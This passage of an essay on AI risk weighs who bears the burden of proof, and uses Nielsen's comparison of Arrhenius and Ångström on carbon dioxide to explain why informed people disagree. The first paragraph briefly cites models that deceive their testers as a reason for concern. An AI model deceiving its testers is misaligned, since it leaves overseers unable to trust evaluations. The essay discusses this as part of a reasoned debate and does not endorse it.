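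Sceptics such as Andreessen hold that people who make an extraordinary claim must provide strong evidence for it before anyone needs to offer survival stories. This is sensible up to a point. If someone warned that a new dam would wake a dragon, the engineers wouldn't need four accounts of how the valley might survive. Likewise, there must be some reason to think AI is dangerous before anyone has to explain how we will survive it. Rapid progress and models that deceive their testers give us more reason to worry about AI than about the dragon, but people can disagree about how strong that reason is.

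Part of the dispute comes from confusing what to believe with what to allow. Neither side bears the burden of proof when people are deciding what to believe, and everyone should weigh the available evidence. But people often do put the burden on one side when they decide what to allow. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. So someone can think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction and still want AI companies to bear the burden of proof.

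### Two scientists and the climate

Nielsen thinks that well-informed people disagree about AI largely because they require different amounts of evidence. Some want direct proof of a catastrophe. Others, including Nielsen, think that scenarios based partly on very simple models are good enough to justify deep concern. His comparison with Arrhenius and Ångström helps explain how both attitudes can be reasonable.

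In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. A few years later, Knut Ångström described an experiment in which changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube barely changed how much heat the gas absorbed. He concluded that adding more to the air would hardly matter. Many scientists at the time found this convincing, and it looked like stronger evidence than a long calculation full of guesses. But the tube was a poor model of the atmosphere, because heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where extra carbon dioxide still makes a difference.

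A careful person in 1905 could have sided with either man. The disagreement ended only in the 1980s and 1990s, when much better models and many more observations produced the modern consensus.

Arrhenius was right about global warming, but that doesn't mean the people who worry about AI are right too. Nielsen notes that many people see the fear of AI as another panic, like those over the population bomb and the Y2K bug. Climate scientists also had most of a century to improve their models while the danger grew slowly. If Christiano is even roughly right about the next three years, AI researchers will have far less time to find out which side has the better model.
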